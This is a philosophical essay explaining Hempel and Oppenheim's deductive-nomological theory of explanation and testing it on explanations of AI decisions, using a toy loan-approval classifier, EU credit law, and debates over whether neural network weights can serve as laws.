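# The deductive-nomological theory of explanation and the explanation of AI decisions

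## Why-questions about AI decisions and a worked example

The deductive-nomological theory of explanation is a philosophical account of what it takes to answer a question such as "why was this loan refused?". Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim gave the theory its classic form in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). In their account, to explain an event is to deduce a description of it from general laws and the particular facts of the case ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"). Many of their examples come from physics, but one concerns a collapse of American cotton prices in the autumn of 1946.

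They acknowledged that the idea was not new. They quoted the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, who held that one explains a fact by stating the laws of causation of which it is an instance, and credited Karl Popper, who had published a version in the 1930s. The theory is now attracting interest in explainable AI, the field that develops methods for explaining what AI systems do. In *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024) attribute this interest to the field's lack of an agreed idea of what an explanation is, despite its many methods. Philosophers of science have debated that question for decades. *DN-Hypo-Pipeline* (2026) describes software that applies the theory directly, using Hempel's scheme as a template for scientific hypotheses written by AI.

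The question about the loan now has legal force in the European Union, where member states have had to apply a new consumer credit directive since 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). Two days later, La Pause Info's *Crédit refusé après une analyse automatisée* (2026) told French readers how to request an explanation and a human review when a lender refuses them credit after an automated analysis. The directive promises a "clear and comprehensible" explanation, including the logic of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. But in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) finds it very unclear what such an explanation must contain. A lender might disclose only that an AI system took part, list the data the system used, describe how those data affect decisions in general or how they affected this one, or provide the mathematical formulas.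 Each of these disclosures answers a different question about the refusal.

### What philosophers mean by an explanation

A why-question is a request for the reason something happened or holds. The English word "explain" covers more than answers to why-questions. People explain what a word means, how to bake a pie, or why they made a decision, when they are really defending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives these examples and notes that Hempel and his successors meant to cover only explanations of why things happen.

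Suppose that Ana has applied for a loan and the bank's software has refused her. A record of the date, amount and outcome may describe the refusal accurately without explaining why it happened. Advice to pay off her credit card and apply again is an instruction, and it doesn't explain what led to the refusal either. Some methods in explainable AI aim to produce this kind of advice, and Ana may well prefer it to an explanation because it gives her something to do.

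Justification is harder to distinguish from explanation. A justification gives grounds for thinking that a decision was a good one, and *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) quotes a survey on the point that it need not describe how anyone reached the decision. Some writers think a refused applicant should get a justification. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, suggest that the legal right to an explanation is arguably aimed more at justifying reasons than at scientific explanation. Górski argues for a broad reading of the right that includes both. He points out that people expect a judge to give the facts of the case, the relevant provisions and an argument that connects them, not a report of which neurons fired, and he thinks a bank owes its customers the same.

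The comparison with the judge holds only up to a point, because a justification can be sound and have nothing to do with how the decision was made. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that her income is too low for a loan. This is true and a good reason to refuse, but the bank's software actually refused her because it refuses everyone in her postcode. She has been given a sound justification but a false explanation, and she has no way of finding out that her address counted against her. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) lists a similar failure, in which the lender cites "employment stability" although the model does not use it. Beisbart and Räz themselves grant that an account of the reasons for a decision needs some underlying explanation of the decision.

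The word "why" is also ambiguous. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, his 1965 restatement of the theory, Hempel distinguished questions that seek an explanation from questions that seek reasons for a belief. If a forecaster announces that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic and someone asks why, that person wants evidence, since the hurricane has not veered yet. Someone who asks "Why did the bank refuse Ana?" already accepts that the bank refused her and wants to know what accounts for it. "Why think that Ana would not repay?" does not presuppose that she wouldn't, and a good answer would be evidence about her finances.

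Hempel and Oppenheim named the two parts of an explanation. The explanandum is the sentence that describes what is to be explained, for instance "the system refused Ana's application". The explanans consists of the sentences offered as the explanation. In their theory, these are general laws and antecedent conditions, the particular facts that yield the explanandum when combined with the laws. The combination must meet four conditions, which the next section describes.

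It matters in practice that the explanandum is a sentence. Hempel's example is the aurora borealis. A request to "explain the aurora" has no clear meaning until the person says what about it needs explaining, such as that it normally appears only at high northern latitudes, or that it comes and goes. "Explain the model" also just names a thing. It becomes a why-question only when someone adds a that-clause, such as that the model refused Ana, or that it refuses more people than it approves.

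### Classifiers, neural networks and the loan rule

The bank's software is a classifier, a system that assigns each input to one of several classes. Here the classes are "approved" and "refused". A feature is one property of the input that the classifier uses. The example has four features, each of which is a yes or a no:

- the applicant's income is sufficient
- the applicant's debt is high
- the applicant has been in employment for two years or more
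- the applicant's postcode is in the north.

The system approves an application if and only if income is sufficient and either debt is not high or employment is two years or more. Three applicants serve as recurring examples. Ana has insufficient income, high debt, short employment and a northern postcode, and the system refuses her application. Ben has sufficient income, high debt and long employment, and the system approves his. Carla matches Ben except that her employment is short, and the system refuses hers.

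The rule never mentions the postcode, so it drops out of the table:

| Income sufficient | Debt high | Employed two years or more | Decision | Applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | approved | |
| yes | no | no | approved | |
| yes | yes | yes | approved | Ben |
| yes | yes | no | refused | Carla |
| no | no | yes | refused | |
| no | no | no | refused | |
| no | yes | yes | refused | |
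| no | yes | no | refused | Ana |

Each row stands for two possible inputs, one from the north and one from elsewhere, which makes 16 in all. Five rows end in refusal, so the system refuses 10 of the 16. If all 16 were equally likely, which they would not be in a real pool of applicants, the chance of refusal would be 10/16, or 62.5%.

In this example, somebody wrote the rule down. Beisbart and Räz contrast such systems, whose creators fully determine the predictions, with machine learning, where the creators specify only how the system learns. In the most common kind of machine learning, the system learns from examples labeled with the correct answers. A lender might use past loans, each marked with whether the borrower repaid.

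A neural network is one kind of system that learns in this way. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and passes a number to the next layer. The last layer produces the output. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the outputs come closer to the correct answers. In a trained network, this process has stopped and the weights are fixed.

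A single unit can reproduce the loan rule. Each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0. Sufficient income has a weight of 2, high debt −1, long employment 1 and the postcode 0, and the unit approves the loan if the total is at least 2. Ben scores 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, so he gets the loan. Carla scores 2 − 1 = 1 and Ana scores −1, so both are refused. The unit also gives the correct decision for the other five rows. Someone who had only the four weights and the threshold could work out the rule in a few minutes.

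That exercise becomes hopeless with large networks, which may contain billions of weights. Beisbart and Räz note that even scientists who know the parameters cannot easily connect the activity of the units with features that people recognise in the data. Such a system is called a black box for this reason. Górski reports that banks tend to settle for simpler models that are accurate enough and that their own specialists can follow, so the toy rule is closer to practice than it looks. Its main simplification is probably the yes/no features, which hide the question of how much counts as "sufficient".

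A language model is a neural network trained on text. It computes which word or word fragment is likely to come next in a text, and it produces whole answers by repeating this step. A bank could describe Carla's finances to a language model in ordinary English and ask for a decision with a reason. The model would generate the reason in the same way as the decision, and nothing in that process guarantees that the reason matches what produced the refusal.

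### Three questions about one refusal

Carla's income is sufficient, but the system refused her. She might want to know why the system gave this output, how the system works in general, or whether the output is right.

Her wording will not always show which of these she means. *Position* (Karimi, 2026) sorts questions about AI by whether they concern the data, the model or a single decision. On this scheme, "How can I change my loan rejection?" concerns a single decision, although it begins with "how". "Why are most successful applicants male?" begins with "why" but concerns the data and the world they came from.

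The system refused Carla because her debt is high, her employment is short, and the rule approves nobody for whom both are true. Researchers call this kind of answer, which explains a single output, a local explanation.

A global explanation describes how the system works in general. For the loan system, the rule itself would be enough, but applicants more often get a summary, such as a ranking of factors by importance. Of the 10 inputs that the system refuses, 8 have insufficient income, so a ranking based on that count would put income first. A letter telling Carla that income matters most would then be true of the system but would mislead her about her own case, because her income was not the obstacle. Górski describes the same pattern, in which a model may give income half the weight overall while an applicant's credit history decides the particular case.

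Courts have disagreed about which kind of account data protection law requires. According to Górski, the Amsterdam court of appeal and Austria's Federal Administrative Court accepted overall weights, while an Advocate General of the EU's Court of Justice, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, also wanted the reasons for the individual result. The Advocate General's view looks better for someone in Carla's position. But one kind of general account, the bank's complete rule, would serve her just as well, because she could deduce the refusal from the rule and her own four answers, which she cannot do with a ranking.

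Explaining an output does not show that the output is right. Martens and colleagues distinguish the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy", and say that even data scientists with experience of causal inference have trouble with the distinction. A model can predict well from features that correlate with repayment without causing it, and short employment might be such a feature. The rule would still explain Carla's refusal, because the explanation concerns what the system did with her data. Similarly, if a clerk had mistyped Ben's employment as short, the system would have refused him. The mistyped entry and the rule would completely explain that refusal, even though it would be a mistake.

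Carla's refusal alone also does not show whether the rule is reliable. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) judges reliability by a model's overall track record. It separates reliability from moral requirements such as fairness, although an unreliable model will almost inevitably fail those too. For Carla's row of the table, the track record would show how many people with sufficient income, high debt and short employment repay their loans, but a bank that refuses all of them never learns this.

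## The deductive-nomological argument and its four conditions

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* appeared in *Philosophy of Science* in April 1948. It grew out of discussions between Hempel and Oppenheim, who could no longer tell their contributions apart, though Hempel alone did the technical work in the last part. The paper opens with an informal survey of explanation in the sciences, and later tries to define "law" and "explanation" exactly for a small artificial language. Hardly anyone responded at first, and Salmon, in *The First Decade (1948-57)*, could recall only one major critical article from those ten years. Serious criticism began around 1958, and Rescher (1997), in *H2O*, wrote that the paper had "launched a thousand others". The collection named after Hempel's 1965 restatement became, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel*, "a scholar's bible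 for generations of graduate students".

### From conditions and laws to the event

The paper's first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then rises fast. Two kinds of statement explain this. The antecedent conditions describe the particular case, in which a glass tube partly filled with mercury goes into hot water. The general laws describe how glass and mercury expand when heated and how poorly glass conducts heat.

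The deduction follows the order of events. Heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and leaves more room inside while the mercury is still cool, and the column sinks. Then the heat gets through to the mercury. Mercury expands considerably more than glass for the same rise in temperature, so it outgrows the extra room and the column climbs. Hempel and Oppenheim drew the general pattern like this:

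```
C1, C2, ..., Ck     antecedent conditions
L1, L2, ..., Lr     general laws
-------------------------------------------
E                   explanandum
```

The C's and L's together make up the explanans, and the line stands for logical deduction. Hempel and Oppenheim wrote that the statements in the thermometer example explain the event "if adequately and completely formulated", and their own version is not quite complete. A complete version would presumably need figures for how much the mercury and the glass expand, and a premise that the glass does not crack.

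Ana's refusal is easier to write out in full:

- **C1:** Ana applied to the system for a loan.
- **C2:** Ana's income is not sufficient.
- **L1:** The system approves an application if and only if income is sufficient and either debt is not high or employment is two years or more.
- **L2:** The system refuses every application that it does not approve.
- **E:** The system refused Ana's application.

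L1 makes sufficient income necessary for approval. C2 rules that out, so the system did not approve Ana's application, and by L2 it refused it. Most people would leave L2 out as too obvious to mention, but without it the conclusion doesn't follow. (The bank's rule takes the place of a law here. Whether a rule about one bank's software deserves that name is a harder question.)

The same refusal can also be deduced from Ana's high debt and short employment, which together rule out approval whatever her income. Hempel considered a case with this structure, in which someone heats and stretches a copper rod at the same time. The heating and the stretching, each with its own law, both explain why the rod got longer. He thought it groundless to call either explanation incomplete, unless the question was how much longer the rod got. By this standard, a letter to Ana that cites only her income can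 be complete. She might still feel misled if she comes back with a better salary and the system refuses her again.

The schema allows any number of laws, but one is always enough. Hempel's example is a piece of ice floating in a beaker of water, where the water level stays the same as the ice melts. The explanation uses Archimedes' principle, the conservation of mass and a law about melting. Together these imply the single narrow law that whenever ice floats in a glass of water at room temperature and melts, the level does not change. Hempel called this a minimal covering law. In Ana's case, the minimal covering law is "the system refuses every application with insufficient income". It is enough to deduce her refusal, but it does not cover anyone whose income is sufficient. Hempel saw no reason to restrict explanations to such laws, since science looks for laws of wide scope.

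### The four conditions

Hempel and Oppenheim laid down four conditions that a law and a set of facts must together meet to explain an event.

First, the explanandum must follow logically from the explanans. If it doesn't, the explanans gives no adequate grounds for it. "The system refuses most people with insufficient income" leaves open that Ana was one of the exceptions. (Hempel later made room for explanations that make an event only highly probable.)

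The explanans must also contain at least one general law, and the deduction must fail without it. Hempel took an example from the philosopher John Dewey, who noticed while washing up that soap bubbles under his upturned glasses first grew and then shrank. The statement "the bubbles first grew and then shrank" entails that the bubbles first grew. This argument is valid and its premise is true, but it doesn't explain why the bubbles grew. Similarly, a bank wouldn't explain why it refused Ana by deducing her refusal from the statement that it had refused both Ana and Carla. The explanans need not contain antecedent conditions, because astronomers can explain how double stars in general move from the laws of celestial mechanics alone.

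The third condition is that the explanans must have empirical content, so that observation or experiment could test it in principle. Hempel and Oppenheim admitted that this condition is redundant, since premises that entail a statement about something observable already have a testable consequence. They listed it separately because some popular explanations violate it, such as the idea that an animal has its camouflage because of a purpose built into the design of the universe.

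Finally, the premises must be true, not just strongly supported by the available evidence. If strong support were enough, an explanation could be correct in one decade and stop being correct in the next, when new evidence came in. Hempel and Oppenheim thought that people would rather say it had never been correct. They made the same point about Bode's formula for the distances of the planets from the sun, which looked like a law in the 1770s. After the discovery of Neptune, whose distance does not fit, astronomers concluded that the formula had never been a law.

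The drawback of this condition, acknowledged in a footnote, is that nobody can ever know for certain that a given statement is a law. By 1962, in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, Hempel had come to think the original argument for the truth condition was questionable, and he separated three notions that it had conflated. A potential explanation has the right form, whether or not its premises are true. A well-confirmed explanation has premises with strong evidence behind them, and a true explanation has true premises. Whether an explanation is well confirmed can change over time, but whether it is true cannot. The distinction is useful to a bank whose staff explain refusals from a manual that turns out to describe last year's software. Their explanations were well confirmed for as long as nobody had reason to doubt the manual, but they were never true.

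Turning the conditions into an exact definition proved difficult. In the formal part of the 1948 paper, T combines all the general premises and C all the particular facts. E must follow from T and C together, but not from C alone. This rules out the argument about the bubbles, but still allows arguments that are partly circular. For example, the loan rule and "Ana's income is insufficient and she lives in the north" together imply "the system refused Ana and she lives in the north", but the only explanation given for her living in the north is that she lives there.

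An obvious remedy would be to forbid C and E to share any content. Hempel and Oppenheim showed that this goes too far:

1. The statement "C or E" follows from C and also follows from E, so it expresses what the two have in common.
2. If they are to share nothing, "C or E" must be empty, that is, true by logic alone. This means that E follows if C is false.
3. E also follows from T if C is true, because that is what the explanation claims.
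4. So E follows from T either way, and the explanation never needed C.

Any explanation that needs its particular facts therefore explains the event, to some extent, by the event itself. Hempel and Oppenheim wrote that the ordinary idea of explanation becomes too vague at this point to give further guidance.

### Explaining the laws themselves

Explaining why a law holds also takes the form of a deduction. For example, one can derive Galileo's law of how bodies fall near the earth's surface from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation together with the earth's mass and radius. Physicists explain the gas law in a similar way from the kinetic theory of heat, which treats a gas as a collection of moving molecules. Such derivations often refer to the small parts that make up a thing, and Hempel and Oppenheim noted the common feeling that only explanations of this kind give real understanding.

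Hempel and Oppenheim used explanation's dependence on laws to make "emergence" less mysterious. This is the idea that a whole can have properties nobody could have predicted from its parts. Favourite examples were water's transparency and its power to quench thirst. They argued that a property is emergent only relative to a theory. For example, a wire joining copper and zinc in sulphuric acid carries a current, which someone can explain and predict only if their theory includes laws about batteries.

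Hempel and Oppenheim could not solve a problem with the explanation of laws. Kepler's laws of planetary motion can be deduced from a premise that joins them with an "and" to Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas. The premises are true, general and testable (at least if Kepler's laws are), and the deduction is valid, but it is pointless because it explains Kepler's laws by Kepler's laws. The derivation of Kepler's laws from Newton's has the same logical form, yet it is one of the great achievements of science. The difference has something to do with Newton's laws being more comprehensive, but Hempel and Oppenheim had no criterion for that. In a footnote they wrote that the explanation of regularities "presents peculiar problems for which we can offer no solution at present", and they restricted their exact definition to particular events.

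Hempel later pointed out that a wider theory often contradicts the law it is supposed to explain. Under Galileo's law a falling body accelerates at a constant rate, but under Newton's theory its acceleration increases very slightly as it nears the ground. True premises cannot entail a false conclusion, so Newton's theory entails only that Galileo's law is very nearly correct for short falls. Hempel called this an approximate deductive-nomological explanation. That seems a sensible description of what physicists do, but it is a looser requirement than the first condition.

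### Laws and accidental truths

The account so far depends on the word "law", as Hempel's school board example shows. In the example, all members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald and Harry Smith is a member, so it follows that he is bald. The premises are true and testable, and the deduction needs the general premise, but his seat on the board does not explain his baldness. By contrast, we can explain why the oxygen in a certain cylinder expanded by citing the fact that somebody heated it at constant pressure and the general statement that all gases expand when heated under constant pressure.

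The philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed a test that separates laws from accidental generalizations. A law supports claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. If someone had heated the gas in the next cylinder, it would have expanded too. The generalization about the board supports no such claim, since a man with a full head of hair would not have lost it by being elected.

The test gives the right answers, but it relies on claims about what would have happened, and philosophers find those no easier to analyse than laws. Hempel and Oppenheim therefore looked for a feature of the statements themselves that distinguishes laws. They considered "every apple in this basket is red", which is true of a certain basket at a certain time but is no more a law than the statement about the board. This might be because it covers only a few objects, or because it mentions a particular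 thing, the basket. However, "all robins' eggs are greenish-blue" looks like a law, though the number of robins' eggs that will ever exist is presumably finite too, and Galileo's law mentions the earth. To count Galileo's law as a law, they distinguished fundamental laws, which may not mention particular things, from derivative laws, which may do so as long as they follow from fundamental ones.

They then found a way around their own restriction. Let "ferple" mean "either an apple in this basket now or a sample of ferric oxide". The sentence "Everything ferple is red" is then true, and it mentions the basket only through the definition of "ferple". To exclude such words, they required the terms of a fundamental law to be "purely qualitative", like "soft" or "liquid" and unlike "lunar" or "medieval". They conceded that they had no exact definition of "purely qualitative" either.

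Even with a definition, the requirement would not be enough. Salmon compares two statements: no sphere of gold has a mass above 100,000 kilograms, and no sphere of enriched uranium does. Both are universal, use the same sort of vocabulary and mention no particular object. But even if both are true of the whole universe for all time, only the one about uranium is a law, because a few kilograms are enough to start a runaway chain reaction. The one about gold would be true only because nobody has ever put that much gold together. Salmon observes that three features seem to go together: being a law, supporting claims about what would have happened, and marking out what is physically possible. To find out whether a statement has one of them, he says, we need to know whether it has another.

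Many proposals have followed. Dretske (1977), in *Laws of Nature*, rejected the whole approach of treating laws as a special class of universal truths. He held that they state relations between properties, such as being a metal and conducting electricity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most popular account is probably David Lewis's "best system" analysis, but no account has won general acceptance. On Lewis's analysis, the laws are the generalisations that belong to the simplest and most informative true description of the world.

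This is a serious gap in the theory, and it affects explanations that scientists actually use. According to Mendel's law of segregation, each of an organism's two versions of a gene has an even chance of ending up in a given sperm or egg cell. Biologists use this law in explanations all the time, although it has known exceptions. Some philosophers still count it as a law. Others don't, and if they are right, there are good explanations without laws and the second condition is wrong. The disagreement is hard to settle without knowing what a law is.

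Hempel avoided using causation to distinguish laws, such as that gases expand when heated, from accidental generalizations, such as that all the members of a school board are bald. He belonged to an empiricist tradition that thought the idea of a cause needed analysis as much as the idea of a law. "Cause", "law", "explanation" and "would have happened" are closely related, and defining one by another looked circular to him. He preferred to analyse causes by means of laws. On his analysis, to say that a lighted cigarette set fire to a haystack is to say that the cigarette fell into the hay and that further conditions held under which fire always follows. He also thought that some explanations are not causal. The length of a pendulum explains how long each swing takes, but it doesn't come before the swing as a cause would. Critics later produced arguments that meet all four conditions and still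 fail to explain, such as one that deduces the height of a flagpole from its shadow.

### Understanding as expecting

We usually know that an event happened before we try to explain it, so we don't need a deduction to establish that it did. Hempel held that the deduction shows that the event, given the circumstances and the laws, "was to be expected", and that in this sense we come to understand why it happened. Dewey's bubbles are a simple case. Dewey took glasses out of hot suds and put them upside down on a plate, which trapped cool air inside. The hot glass warmed the air, which expanded and pushed out the soap film, and as the glass cooled the film drew back in. Someone who knew the circumstances and the laws beforehand could have predicted what the bubbles would do.

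Salmon calls the idea "nomic expectability", or expectability on the basis of laws. People can also expect things on other grounds. Hempel quotes a passage from Galileo's *Two New Sciences* in which a character called Sagredo has heard from gunners that a cannon shoots farthest when it points up at 45 degrees. Sagredo has good reason to expect this, and so do the gunners, who have seen it many times. But he remarks that understanding why it happens is worth far more than the testimony of others or even repeated experiment. Galileo provides that understanding by deducing the result from his laws of motion. The same laws also imply that shots aimed equally far above and below 45 degrees land at the same distance, which, as far as Galileo knew, no gunner had noticed.

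Ana could be in the gunners' position. A friend at the bank might tell her, from long experience, that "people like you never get these loans". If the friend is reliable, Ana will expect the refusal but won't understand it. If she instead worked it out from the rule and her own income, she would understand why to expect it.

### The knee and the inkwell

Most everyday explanations mention no laws at all. Michael Scriven, who cared more about how people use the word "explain" than about formal languages, based the best-known objection to the theory on this fact. Suppose you reach for a dictionary, your knee catches the table, and the ink bottle tips over and ruins the carpet. If someone asks what happened, you can say that you knocked over the ink, and that is a complete explanation. A caveman could have given it with the same certainty. If someone demands the law behind it, you might say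 that a hard enough knock tips over any bottle that isn't too secure, but "hard enough" only means hard enough to tip it over. Scriven doubted that anyone could turn this into a true universal law, and he thought the explanation didn't need one.

Scriven did give laws a role in justifying explanations. In an example that Salmon describes in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a car radiator bursts because someone left the car outside without antifreeze on a night when the temperature fell to 10 degrees Fahrenheit. If a sceptic challenges this explanation, one can cite the law that water expands when it freezes. For Scriven, the explanation was complete without the law, which justifies it much as a rule of logic justifies a step in a proof without being one of the steps.

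Hempel and Oppenheim had already discussed a similar case in 1948, in which a car overturned "because" a tyre blew out at high speed. They regarded this explanation as incomplete. Many cars have blowouts and stay upright, so nobody could have predicted the accident from the blowout and the speed alone.

In reply to Scriven, Hempel distinguished the claim that the knee caused the stain from the evidence for it. Someone may have excellent evidence for the claim without knowing any law. But anyone who makes the claim is asserting more than that the knock came before the stain. Hempel thought they could only be adding that events of the first kind, in circumstances like these, regularly lead to events of the second. The claim therefore implies that some suitable law exists, even if nobody can state it. He compared such a claim to a note saying that a treasure is hidden somewhere, which becomes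 more valuable as it gives the location more precisely.

Hempel also saw no clear reason why only laws should belong to the justification. People who say that an ice cube melted because it was floating in water at room temperature leave out a particular fact as well, that the air around it stayed warm. He added that the caveman's certainty may be misplaced. If the caveman assumes that any opaque liquid stains any cloth, he will wrongly expect mercury to stain a rug and ink to stain a fabric treated against it. Hempel did not object to treating laws as rules of inference instead of premises, since they would still be indispensable to explanations.

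Hempel's reply describes well what people commit themselves to when they blame the knee. If another knee hit another table in just the same way and the bottle stayed put, we would look for a difference between the two cases. But the reply is a weaker defence of nomic expectability. On Hempel's own account, the speaker claims only that there were *some* further conditions under which a spill always follows. The only evidence that those unnamed conditions held may be that the ink spilled, so nobody could have used the claim beforehand to predict the spill. Yet the owner of the carpet seems to understand why it is stained. This understanding seems to come from learning the cause, and the hidden law, if there is one, seems to add little.

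If Hempel's argument about the hidden law fails, the inkwell example is an explanation without a law or a deduction, and the theory is wrong about what every explanation must contain. Salmon later concluded that Hempel and Scriven had different conceptions of explanation, Hempel's centred on inference and Scriven's on causes. He found Hempel's most appealing where scientists derive regularities from wider ones, as when they derive Kepler's laws from Newton's theory. This is awkward for Hempel, because he and Oppenheim had no exact definition of explanation for such cases.

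### A standard for explanations

Hempel meant his theory as a standard for judging explanations, not a description of how scientists talk. He compared it with the logician's definition of a mathematical proof. Hardly any published proof matches that definition, because mathematicians skip steps and leave premises unstated, but the definition lets us judge whether a gap invalidates the proof. Hempel's standard is also public, since two people can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises even if only one of them finds the explanation satisfying.

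The theory's greatest strength is probably that it requires more than a feeling of understanding, which is easy to produce. Hempel and Oppenheim discussed biologists who attributed the phenomena of life to an "entelechy", or vital force. The problem with entelechies was that there were no testable laws about them. Gravitational fields are also invisible, but physicists have laws about how strong they are and how bodies move in them, and ways to test those laws. Empathy can also produce a feeling of understanding without explaining anything. We find it easy to understand if the people of a heavily bombed town lose heart, and just as easy if they become defiant, so our empathy doesn't explain why one happened rather than the other. Similarly, a bank that told Ana its AI had found her "not the right fit" would not be explaining the decision unless it could also say what makes an applicant fit.

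The theory is equally useful for explanations that have some merit but are incomplete. Some are merely abbreviated, such as "the butter melted because I put it in a hot pan", where anyone can supply the missing law. Others are partial, because even with the law restored they account for less than they seem to. Hempel's example is a slip of the pen that Sigmund Freud made in September, when he wrote "Thursday, October 20th" in his notes. Freud was short of patients, and one had announced her arrival for October 20th, so he attributed the slip to a wish that it were already October. If it is a law that slips express hidden wishes, it follows that he would make some slip expressing that wish, but not that he would write that date in that place. Still others are only sketches, like the story of the burst tyre, where both laws and conditions are missing and someone would have to do research to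 find them.

Carla's case shows why it helps to ask what an explanation is missing. Suppose the bank writes that it refused her because her debt is high. Adding a law is not enough to complete this abbreviated explanation, because no true law leads from high debt alone to refusal. Ben's debt is also high, and the system approved him. The letter leaves out a fact too, Carla's short employment, and anyone who has the bank's rule will discover this when they try to complete the deduction.

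## What can serve as the law when an AI system decides

The general premise in the deduction of Carla's refusal is the loan rule, which somebody at the bank wrote down. Most AI systems have no such written rule. Engineers trained them on examples, and the result was a file of numbers. A deductive-nomological explanation of a system's decisions still needs a true general premise. People have proposed using rules from the field in which the system works, the file of numbers itself, a simpler model that imitates the system, or regularities that researchers find inside it.

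### Rules that people write

One way to get a general premise is to build the system out of rules in the first place. MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford wrote in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections, contained several hundred if-then rules. A doctor could ask how the program had reached a conclusion, and it displayed the rules it had applied and the facts about the patient that had triggered them. Such a trace is almost a DN explanation as it stands. The rules are the general premises and the patient's test results are the antecedent conditions. (Many of MYCIN's rules supported their conclusions only to a degree, so the argument was not always a strict deduction.)

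A trace of the rules the program applied explains why it recommended a drug, whether or not those rules are medically sound. The rules are true of the program because it followed them in making the recommendation.

Systems that learn from data have since replaced most programs of this kind, but some researchers want to bring the rules back as a second layer. Hakizimana and Ledezma Espino (2025), in *Nomological Deductive Reasoning for Trustworthy, Human-Readable, and Actionable AI Outputs*, based their approach on Hempel's scheme. They used a public dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants with 20 features each, and trained a random forest on 700 of them. A random forest is a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees, each a branching series of questions. The forest then sorted the other 300 applicants into good and bad credit risks.

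They also wrote 15 "laws" of lending by hand. One classifies anyone with more than two existing loans as high risk, and another classifies anyone who owns property as not high risk. For each prediction, a reasoning program looked for laws that led from the applicant's data to the predicted class. It then produced an explanation, for example that the applicant has bad credit because, "based on banking laws", multiple financial obligations increase the risk. They report that the combined system was 97% accurate and that the laws supported all 300 predictions. They have not yet tested the explanations on users.

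The laws conflict, which makes their perfect score for consistency less impressive. One law classes a homeowner with three loans as a high risk and another does not, so the two cannot both be true. The laws also conflict for a young applicant who wants a long loan. Since anything follows from contradictory premises, the laws would support approving the homeowner as readily as refusing them. Hakizimana and Ledezma Espino acknowledge that their framework cannot handle conflicting rules.

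Even a consistent set of such laws would not explain the AI's decision. The laws are about borrowers, so they imply that an applicant is a high risk, not that the random forest classified the applicant as one. In one of the paper's comparisons, the laws explained a bad rating by the applicant's lack of a checking account. According to LIME, a method that estimates how much each feature influenced a single output, the applicant's status as a foreign worker counted most. LIME can be wrong, but if it was right here, the laws provided a respectable reason for a decision that was based mainly on something else.

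This problem would disappear if the system decided by applying the laws. Hakizimana and Ledezma Espino describe such an arrangement in one part of their paper, where the forest only picks out influential features and the laws determine the outcome. A bank that worked this way could give every applicant a short derivation that was true of its system. But it would be returning to something like an expert system, with accuracy limited by its rules.

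### The network as its own law

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argued that nobody needs to add any rules, because a trained network already supplies everything that a DN explanation requires. The single unit that reproduces the loan rule shows what they have in mind. Carla's refusal follows from its weights like this:

- **L:** For every application, the system adds 2 for sufficient income, −1 for high debt, 1 for long employment and 0 for a northern postcode, and it refuses the application if the total is below 2.
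- **C:** Carla applied with sufficient income, high debt and short employment.
- **E:** Her total was 2 − 1 = 1, so the system refused her application.

Their own example is a network with 18 layers that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. In clinical use, it agreed with experts on 90% of images. To explain why it put an image in a certain category, one lists every weight, every connection and the numbers that encode the image, and adds the law that the network assigns an image to the most probable class. (They also list the output among the premises, which would make the explanation circular, but the deduction works without it.) A network of this design has about 11 million weights, so the derivation is very long, but it is still a deduction.

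Erasmus and colleagues call the general claim the indefeasibility thesis. If an event follows from a law, it also follows from any larger set of laws that together entail that law, so making an explanation more complicated never stops it from being an explanation. It does make the explanation harder to understand, but understanding also depends on the person. An engineer may follow a derivation that a radiologist can't. Some valid deductions, such as the computer-assisted proof that four colours are enough for any map, are too long for anyone to hold in mind. On this view, people who complain that a network is unexplainable already have an explanation and need a more understandable one.

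The derivation takes the weights as given. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, sorts explanations of machine learning by what they explain and what they use to explain it. An explanation that uses the trained model to explain an output need not mention the training. A bank could therefore derive the decision to refuse Carla without knowing why employment has a weight of 1.

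### Are weights laws?

Páez replies in *Axe the X in XAI* that the thesis is either trivial or false. It is trivial if an explanation is just the set of causes that produced the output, since every output has causes. He thinks it is false if it means that someone can always write a true text that explains the output.

One of Páez's objections is that weights are particular facts. Hempel insisted that laws are not "conveniently telescoped summaries of finite sets of data", and Páez thinks that a description of a trained model is such a summary, a long conjunction of statements about individual weights. The model is also custom-made for one purpose, and its features need not correspond to anything outside its dataset.

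Employment's weight of 1 in the bank's software is a particular fact, but premise L is more than a list of weights. It covers every application, and the weights appear in it much as the acceleration of falling bodies appears in Galileo's law. Hempel's remark does not apply to the rule, even though the loan system has only 16 possible inputs and a table of 16 lines could replace the rule, because each line covers any number of people, including those who never apply. If Carla's sister has the same finances as Carla, the rule implies that the system would have refused her too. Nothing about the sister would follow from a log of last year's refusals, which would only summarize particular instances. By Goodman's test, the rule therefore resembles a law, unlike the log or the statement about the bald school board.

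The rule is still an odd sort of law. It mentions a particular thing, the bank's system, which Hempel and Oppenheim allowed only in laws that follow from more fundamental ones. Presumably it does follow from the laws of physics and a description of the bank's computers and software, though nobody would work through the derivation. It also stops being true when the bank changes the software, so a careful explanation would name the version. Philosophers can't settle whether the rule is a law without an agreed account of laws. But Páez's claim that there is nothing general in a trained model is hard to accept. Elsewhere in the chapter, he likens models to laws of nature because they cover infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs.

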